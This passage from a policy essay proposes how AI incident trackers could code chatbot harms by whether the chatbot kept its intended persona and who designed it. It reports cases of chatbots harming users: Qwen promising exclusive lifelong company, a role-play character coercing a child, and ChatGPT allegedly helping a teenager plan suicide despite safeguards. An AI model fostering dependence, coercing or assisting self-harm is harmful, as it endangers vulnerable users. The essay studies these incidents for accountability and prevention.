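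A persona field could help developers find conversations that destabilise a model, but it could also let lawyers quote "behaved as designed" in a complaint. That risk would give companies a reason to keep quiet or to describe every incident as an accident, which would matter most if they supplied most of the reports. At present, public trackers rely mainly on journalists and court documents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' securities filings and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. Trackers therefore have little company cooperation to lose, at least until new laws make companies a bigger source of reports.

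Wei and Heim note that the public databases generally aim at learning, and they doubt that a database alone can do much for accountability beyond making people aware of harm. This is a good reason to word a persona field for learning, with a label such as "departed from its intended character" that describes conduct. A tracker's editors are in no position to reach a verdict such as "company at fault". However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the field's unsolved questions, and the answer affects what information a report needs.

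### Reasons to separate them

The most practical reason to code the two apart is that their remedies differ. In a study of harm to children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents by main failure. They classed 196 as technical failures of the model, such as unreliability or fabrication, and 779 as failures in how people designed, deployed or governed the product. They concluded that testing models can't catch most of the reported harms to children, and that different failures call for different people to act. They could not have reached these conclusions just by counting harmed children. Similarly, a steadier model might have helped Qwen's user, but helping R required a change to the product.

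This benefit is easily lost when one label combines different problems. They filed Sewell Setzer's death, for example, under "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", a category with 146 incidents. The label covers both users' overreliance and companies' misleading design, so anyone who wants to know which was involved in each incident has to go back to the news reports.

The responsible party differs too. Alibaba trained Qwen's default persona, an unknown author probably wrote "Mafia Husband", and Replika's maker changed Lily Rose. Jiao and colleagues did not record who provided or deployed each system, so they had to rely on other people's research when they recommended how to divide duties between model developers and the companies that build on their models. A tracker that recorded who set a character's traits would provide some of the missing evidence.

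Calling designed conduct a malfunction also hides the fact that somebody chose it. Jiao and colleagues follow safety engineering in defining a failure mode as the manner in which a system "departs from intended function". Taken literally, this would mean that a character that coerces people exactly as written has no failure mode, although their own list includes design failures. A reader who sees "malfunction" will look for a fault in the model and may never ask who chose the behaviour. The choice need not be a bad one, and many people would defend Replika's removal of erotic role-play, for example. But people can only defend or criticise a choice if the record shows that somebody made it.

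Finally, a combined count can mislead. Suppose a tracker records 60 drifting assistants and 40 harmful characters in one year, and 30 and 60 in the next. The total falls from 100 to 90 even though the number of harmful characters recorded rises by half. Separate counts would show that rise, but not how many people were hurt. The AI Incident Database has one record for Replika's change, which affected thousands of companions, and one for R's case, which concerns one child.

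### Objections and replies

Editors can't see inside companies, so a label that depends on what a designer wanted may be little more than a guess. Paeth and colleagues think some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. Some facts, such as the exact configuration of a model, are unavailable to outsiders. Others may be impossible for anyone to establish, because a company's logs were inadequate or a downstream user customised the system, so even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. They still think editors should carry on, since aviation and cybersecurity keep incident records despite similar uncertainty.

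This objection applies even more strongly to the AI Incident Database's existing intent label, which doesn't show how certain the coder was. An intended character is also easier to establish than a motive, because the coder only has to find out what the chatbot was supposed to be like, not why anyone wanted it that way.

Companies could also exploit the distinction. If a company announced that its companion was "free to express any feeling", it could argue that no insult was ever out of character. Broad internal rules might have the same effect if coders assumed that a company intended everything its rules allowed. Meta's rules, for example, would then make Billie's flirting part of her intended character. Coders can avoid this by treating such rules as outer limits and looking for evidence of the character the company intended.

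If the published character is too vague to judge against, the coder should enter "unknown". If it is permissive enough to include the harmful conduct, the incident moves from the count of departures to the count of harmful designs, and the total stays the same. The company gains from a permissive character only if people treat departures as the sole measure of failure, so a tracker should never publish the count of departures alone.

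A more technical objection to coding the two apart is that both kinds of harm come from the same ability to play roles, and the same tool might reduce both. Activation capping, which keeps a model close to its assistant persona, might stabilize Qwen and also make "Mafia Husband" gentler. But in Qwen, capping restores the character that the developer presumably wanted, while in "Mafia Husband" it would override what the author wrote. The site would therefore have to decide whether its adult users should lose the character, a product decision that Qwen's case doesn't require.

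*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests a subtler version of this objection. It sorts the factors behind an incident into design and development choices, the context, and the system's errors, and treats the three as complementary. The errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the design and the context. On this view, Qwen's drift was also partly a result of design, because Alibaba chose how to train the model. That is a good argument against making coders choose between "design" and "error" as the cause, but they can still record whether the conduct matched the character.

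The distinction may not matter to the injured person. Knox and colleagues define an AI companion as any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so by their definition, Qwen would be a companion to a user who came to depend on it. A promise of lifelong company could isolate that user just as badly if a writer had scripted it. Trackers should therefore record harm and its severity in their own fields and never adjust them based on the persona field. The persona field is still useful because the mechanism matters for preventing further cases.

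The extra work for editors is harder to dismiss. In 2024, when the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with labels from Georgetown's harm taxonomy and 188 with labels from the taxonomy of technical failures. Optional labels take work, and most records lacked one or both sets.

Editors may also disagree. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduce disagreement but can't remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. For example, two annotators could easily have different ideas of how a mafia husband character talks. Jiao and colleagues had two people code 150 incidents separately and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The coders reached 0.73 on the category of harm but only 0.67 on the failure. By convention, firm conclusions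 need more than 0.80, so the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

AI coders could save time. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident and quote the passage that supported each label. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed with a human coder's at 0.92 on a similar scale. The weaker results are more relevant to personas. When a second Claude model coded a sample, the two models' labels agreed at 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided a system, but at 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. Related models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Nobody seems to have tested people or models on a persona field.

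### Three schemes tried on three cases

The simplest scheme would add one label, "persona-related", to any incident in which the chatbot's character mattered. Another would make the editor choose between "persona breakdown" and "persona-design harm". The most detailed would have two independent fields, one recording whether the conduct fitted the intended character and the other recording who set that character. Both would allow "mixed" and "unknown".

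The table applies each scheme to the same three cases, on the assumption that a real user had the conversation researchers staged with Qwen and that the creator of "Mafia Husband" did write him to be coercive.

| Case | One label | Two exclusive labels | Two independent fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen promises a user lifelong, exclusive company | Persona-related | Persona breakdown | Departed; developer |
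| "Mafia Husband" coerces a child | Persona-related | Persona-design harm | Fitted; character's author |
| Lily Rose rejects her "husband" after Replika's change | Persona-related | Persona-design harm, though he might call it a breakdown | Fitted; company |

The single label would be quick to apply, editors would probably agree on it, and it would help researchers find relevant cases. But it gives the same result for all three, so it can't help anyone choose a remedy or identify who should act.

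The exclusive labels separate Qwen from "Mafia Husband" but work poorly for incidents that contain both kinds of conduct. The Replika record may include unintended personality changes as well as intended refusals. Adam Raine's case is similar, because ChatGPT seems to have followed some of its alleged instructions and broken others. An editor limited to one label per incident would have to leave out one kind of conduct.

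Li and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing several failures per incident. When people filed AI-generated falsehoods in court, the researchers coded both the chatbot's fabrication and the user's failure to check it, because the harm required both. They point out that preventing either one might have prevented the harm. Sidhu and colleagues ask more generally whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative.

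Adding "mixed" and "unknown" to the exclusive labels would solve much of this with a single field, but the second field is still worth having. It separates "Mafia Husband", which an author wrote, from Lily Rose, which a company altered. With a single field, the two would share a label. The second field also lets an editor record what is known when the rest is unclear. A coder might hesitate between "mixed" and "unknown" for the conduct of "Big sis Billie", but could still use the second field to record that Meta created the character, which is plain.

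The second field should name whoever set the intended character, even if the chatbot departed from it. For example, Alibaba set Qwen's assistant persona, but nobody designed the devoted companion that Qwen became. Without this rule, some coders would enter Alibaba and others the user whose messages drew the model away from the assistant persona.

Two independent fields also don't record whether a companion changed. Lily Rose is coded "fitted; company", but a companion whose maker had designed her to be cold from the first day would get the same code. The editor therefore has to explain in the text that the change itself caused the harm. The fields don't cover guardrails either, so a missing crisis message needs its own entry, whichever character the user was talking to.

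### The price of "unknown"

The scheme with two independent fields holds up best against the objections. Coders don't have to guess intentions, they can still record an incident when the specification is vague, and they can mark cases where design and error both contributed. A tracker could also adopt the scheme without replacing anything it already uses. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause trouble because legal duties depend on them, whereas several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. Editors could therefore add the two fields as an optional set for chatbot records only.

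The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose already does something similar. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and then gives its intended use, its actual use and any suspected causes. Many answers can be "unknown", and a later report can update them. But the only intended-use option for chatbots is "conversational AI", which would cover both ChatGPT and "Mafia Husband", so the template would still need a way to record persona.

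The main drawback is that many entries will be "unknown", which will weaken the statistics. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) handles this openly by showing how much its results depend on contested labels. The registry has 487 records about AI agents, with separate fields for who acted, how the event became public and whether anyone was really harmed. It flags 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved real harm. Leaving out the debatable records gives 32%. Resolving them all to make the figure as low as possible gives 27%, and resolving them all to make it as high as possible gives 42%.

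Persona fields would start with a much wider range. Only two of the eight AI Incident Database records compared earlier let a reader even partly tell breakdown from design, and both point to design. If the other six were coded "unknown", harmful design could account for anything from 25% to 100% of the eight. Court documents and character definitions would settle some of the six, but a trend based on such numbers would mean very little. Trend counts are therefore the weakest reason to add the fields now.

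The fields could still be useful for individual cases. Kumar and colleagues found that, for 390 of the 487 records, their sources didn't show whether safety controls had worked. They left that information out of their statistics but kept the descriptions so people could look up relevant cases. A developer trying to stop an assistant from drifting out of its persona would benefit from a short list of confirmed cases, even if most chatbot records could not yet be classified.

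## How would a coder record a case?

No tracker seems to have published steps for judging a chatbot's conduct against its intended character, so this procedure is a proposal. The coder records whether the chatbot kept to its character and who set that character in two independent fields. Other entries cover guardrails, evidence and confidence.

1. Identify the product and whoever wrote the persona. On a site with many characters, name the character as well as the site.
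2. Look for evidence of the intended character that dates from the time of the harmful conduct.
3. Compare the conduct with that evidence. If the chatbot did several harmful things, compare each one separately.
4. Enter "kept", "left", "mixed" or "unknown".
5. Record any guardrail failure in its own entry, whether or not the chatbot kept to its character.
6. Quote the evidence and mark each entry "known" or "potential".
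7. Revise the record when a court filing, chat log or character definition appears.

"Mixed" means the coder has evidence of both kinds of conduct. If one reply fits the character and another is impossible to judge, the coder should enter "kept" for the first and "unknown" for the second.

A coder can record an author without knowing who they are. The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page covers Incident 975, about at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. The deployers listed there include "Unidentified online communities using chatbots", as well as sites such as Character.AI and JanitorAI. R's record could have a similar entry for whoever wrote "Mafia Husband".

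Guardrails need their own entry because a single label for the main failure can leave out a guardrail failure. When Jiao and colleagues coded Sewell Setzer's death, they noted that the app had not directed him to crisis help. But they counted only one main failure per incident, so the missing crisis response is in none of their totals. In their registry of AI agents, Kumar and colleagues separately record what the guardrail was and whether something got past it. For chatbots, an editor could choose from "none in place", "in place but failed", "worked" and "unknown".

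The words "known" and "potential" come from Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy of technical failures. Paeth and colleagues note that editors can later upgrade or downgrade a label marked this way. The MIT repository's incident tracker already has columns for confidence and missing information, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), so these entries wouldn't need a new kind of database.

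### Which evidence counts most?

| Rank | Evidence of the intended character | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The character definition or system prompt in force at the time | Usually private |
| 2 | A published specification | Leaves out details |
| 3 | Marketing | Vague, and written to sell |
| 4 | A company statement after the event | The company knows what people accuse it of |
| 5 | A press description | Second-hand |

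The ranking applies to documents, wherever the coder finds them. If a newspaper prints a character's definition, the coder should rank it as a definition, though an excerpt may leave out something important.

A published specification comes second because it is general. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, 12 February version) says that the public text may not include every detail, but that it is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". The system prompt would be better evidence of ChatGPT's instructions on a given day, but a coder can't get it just by asking ChatGPT, because the *Model Spec* tells the model to keep system messages confidential.

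A company's later statement ranks low because the company has a reason to choose its words carefully. Calling a reply a malfunction makes the harm look like an accident, while blaming misuse makes it look like the user's fault. OpenAI has written that its safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations, and it has also told a court that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. Either account may be true, but both help the company. In the OECD's monitor, *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) sensibly notes the company's misuse argument and still classes the event as an incident.

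Later statements can also describe a different product. Fortune (2025) reports that on the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding emotional reliance. That comparison doesn't show how OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to behave.

A company's statement deserves more weight when it admits something that hurts the company, as when OpenAI conceded that it was wrong to launch the flattering update to GPT-4o. Even a self-serving statement ranks above a press description, because the company at least knows what it was aiming for.

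The ranking deliberately leaves out the chat itself, because if a coder infers the intended character from the chatbot's conduct, the conduct will always seem to fit. For example, the character "Beth Dutton" kissed a tester although her definition ruled it out, and a coder with only the transcript would have entered "kept".

### Finding the right version

A coder could easily choose the wrong version of OpenAI's Model Spec for the Raine case. The AI Incident Database dates the incident 11 April 2025, the day Adam Raine died, and one version of the Model Spec has the same date (OpenAI, 2025). A coder who matched the dates would be judging months of conversations by a version published only as they ended.

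Allmendinger and colleagues use a better rule. They date an incident from when the harm began, if the records show it. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, when the current version of the Spec was the first draft, published on 8 May with OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The February 2025 version replaced it about two months before he died, so the coder needs both versions.

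In the February and April versions, some harmful requests call for "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI (2025) had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". A coder who used the October text would be judging ChatGPT by an instruction written after Adam's death.

The version of the Spec published at the time of an incident shows what OpenAI wanted then, which is what the coder needs for this field. But the model in use may have been trained on an earlier version, so the coder can't use the published text to explain why the model behaved differently.

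### Three records filled in

The table applies the procedure to R's chats on Character.AI, Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, and Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Entry | R (Incident 1498) | Replika change (Incident 474) | Raine (Incident 1192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and persona | Character.AI: "Mafia Husband", "School Bully", "Best Friend" | Replika: users' individual companions | ChatGPT: default assistant |
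| Who set the character | Unknown: another user or the company | The company | OpenAI |
| Conduct | "Mafia Husband" and "School Bully": kept. "Best Friend": unknown | Rejections: kept. Lost memories: unknown | Mixed |
| Guardrail | Age limit: in place but failed. Crisis response: unknown | No failure reported | In place but failed |
| Best evidence of the character | The characters' names | Accounts of the company's change | The Model Specs of May 2024 and February 2025 |
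| Confidence in "kept", "left" or "mixed" | Potential | Known | Potential |
| What could change the entry | Definitions and full chats | Internal notes on the update | Sealed transcripts and the system prompt |

**R.** The AI Incident Database names the three characters but gives no author or definition for any of them. The coder has only the names, so can record "kept" as no more than "potential". If the definition of "School Bully" turned out to allow teasing but rule out violence, the entry would change to "left".

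To code "Best Friend", the coder would need both its author's definition of the character and a transcript of what it wrote when R acted out a suicide scenario. If the definition described a protective friend and the character encouraged her, the entry would be "left". If the definition set up a tragic story about two friends, the same replies might be "kept". Until both documents are available, the right entry is "unknown". Character.AI's records would also show which account created each character. Characters can disappear from the site, as the *Game of Thrones* ones did, so an editor who finds a relevant character page should save a copy.

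The AI Incident Database entry on Replika rests on a single press report and covers two complaints, that companions rejected sexual advances and that they forgot things about their users. The company removed erotic role-play deliberately, so the rejections fit the character it wanted by then. Nothing shows whether it also meant to affect the companions' memories. An internal description of the update could settle that. If it listed only the change to sexual content, a coder would change the memory loss to "left" and code the whole record as "mixed".

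This case also shows why the coder should check a document's date before its rank. Before the change, Replika had offered subscribers a companion to "roleplay married life" with. Marketing ranks above press reports, so a coder who ignored the date might wrongly conclude that a companion playing a wife broke character when it refused sex. If the company was still making that offer after the change, the evidence would conflict, and the coder should lower "known" to "potential". The record's text should also explain that the change itself caused the harm.

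**Raine.** The *First Amended Complaint* quotes OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT, and a coder can check some of them. TIME also quotes the July 2022 rule to refuse conversations about self-harm and the May 2024 rule not to change or quit them, which supports the family's account on these points.

Their account of the February version is less complete. In the opening summary, they allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" and only told ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations. But the February text's section on risky situations also includes a rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the accompanying example, the model declines to answer a question about suicide methods and gives a crisis number.

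The family also argue that ChatGPT couldn't both stay in the conversation and avoid reinforcing self-harm. In the February version, staying in the conversation was a default that users could override. The self-harm rule took priority if the two conflicted, and nobody outside OpenAI could override it. So OpenAI's written intention was clearer than the complaint suggests, although a model trained on both instructions might still have handled them badly.

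"Mixed" seems the best entry for the conduct. ChatGPT kept listening, as OpenAI wanted. But under the same passage of the February text, the assistant should also gently encourage people to seek other support, and ChatGPT urged Adam not to leave a sign that his family might find. The entry is only "potential" because the family's lawyers selected the public excerpts. The full transcripts could show that such replies were rare, or that they became common as the months passed.

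The guardrail entry is better supported. If the quoted messages are accurate, ChatGPT broke the self-harm rule when it helped Adam plan. Fortune reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. So the safeguards detected at least some of the danger and sometimes responded, but they did not stop ChatGPT from giving harmful help. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) describes all of this only as a "malfunction or design failure".

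### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat a character's cruelty as a breakdown of the assistant persona. If a chatbot mocks a child while playing a bully, the character's author probably wanted the mockery, and the coder should ask who wrote the character and how a child reached it.

Another mistake is to infer the persona from the brand. Character.AI hosts millions of characters, from therapists to gangsters, so a record that names only the site doesn't show how the character involved was meant to behave. Replika is more uniform, but a paying user could still choose between a mentor and a spouse. ChatGPT now has selectable personalities too. If the record doesn't identify the character or setting, the coder should usually mark the conduct "unknown".

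Coders may also mistake a safety policy for the persona, because a developer's specification often contains both. *SpecEval* (2025) describes OpenAI's specification as ranging from explicit safety constraints to subjective traits such as empathy. OpenAI partly separates the two. In its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), "Stay in bounds" sets out when the model should refuse, and "Be approachable" describes its warm, empathetic default style. "Be approachable" is better evidence of the persona. If coders counted every broken safety rule as a departure from the persona, the conduct field would repeat the guardrail entry.

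On a character site, a coder making the same mistake would record "Mafia Husband" as a malfunction because the company's guidelines forbid some of the character's messages. For a general assistant, though, a coder can count one reply as both leaving the character and failing a guardrail.

### Would two coders agree?

Suppose two coders judge the same 50 cases and can enter only "left" or "kept". The figures in this table are invented.

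| | Second coder: left | Second coder: kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: left** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **First coder: kept** | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 34 of the 50 cases, or 0.68. But some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each coder enters "left" for 40% of cases and "kept" for 60%. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the cases. Cohen's kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

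κ = (0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33

These coders' agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only 50 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.60, so their real agreement might be barely better than chance.

The published counts would not show the coders' disagreement, because each coder would report 20 cases of "left" and 30 of "kept". They both chose "left" for only 12 cases, and at least one of them chose it for 28, so breakdowns could make up anywhere from 24% to 56% of the cases. If the count rose from 20 to 25 the next year, nobody could tell whether chatbots had become less stable or the coders had read the evidence differently.

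If the coders settled the 16 disputed cases by discussion, another pair might settle them differently. With agreement this low, a tracker should publish the 34 agreed cases, list the others as disputed, and not report a trend. Letting coders answer "unknown" would probably help, since many disputes would involve cases with very little evidence.

Real studies have done better than this, with one exception. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted failures in a working AI service into four technical causes, such as faulty infrastructure. Jiao and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha (α), for two of the labels in their study of harm to children. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) compared a language model's coding of chatbot replies with a human's.

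| Study | What the coders judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical cause | 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main failure | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to assume the worst case | 150 incidents | κ = 0.58 |
| *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* | Whether the chatbot accepted being the user's only confidant | 111 replies | κ = 0.28 |

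The engineers who coded technical causes presumably knew far more about their systems than a coder can learn about a chatbot from the news. Jiao and colleagues' work is the closest comparison. Their coders disagreed most where the categories were open to argument, as with improper use and malicious use, which differ mainly in what the user intended. A persona field depends on what a designer intended, so coders could well disagree about it too.

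The lowest figure is for conduct very similar to Qwen's promise of exclusive company. The researchers left that field out of their analysis because agreement was too poor. Relationships with chatbots can still be coded. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports alphas from 0.53 to 0.82 for individual signs of reliance on AI companions, including 0.71 for claims of exclusivity. Coders may find it easier to spot a particular kind of statement than to judge whether a chatbot went along with a wish.

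Trackers should publish kappa alongside the percentage of agreement, because the percentage can mislead when one label is rare. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed on about 97% of records for both "incident investigation" and "conflict of interest protections", but kappa was 0.88 for the first and only 0.17 for the second. One annotator applied the conflict-of-interest label three times and the other eight, and they both applied it to only one record. If nearly all companion cases were "kept", two coders could agree on almost every case and still disagree about most of the breakdowns.

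A tracker could have two coders test the persona field on 50 real records before adopting it, each noting which document they relied on. If they disagree on a record where one used an advertisement and the other a news story, a clearer rule about evidence might fix the disagreement. If they disagree after reading the same description, the description is probably too vague to judge against, and both should have entered "unknown".
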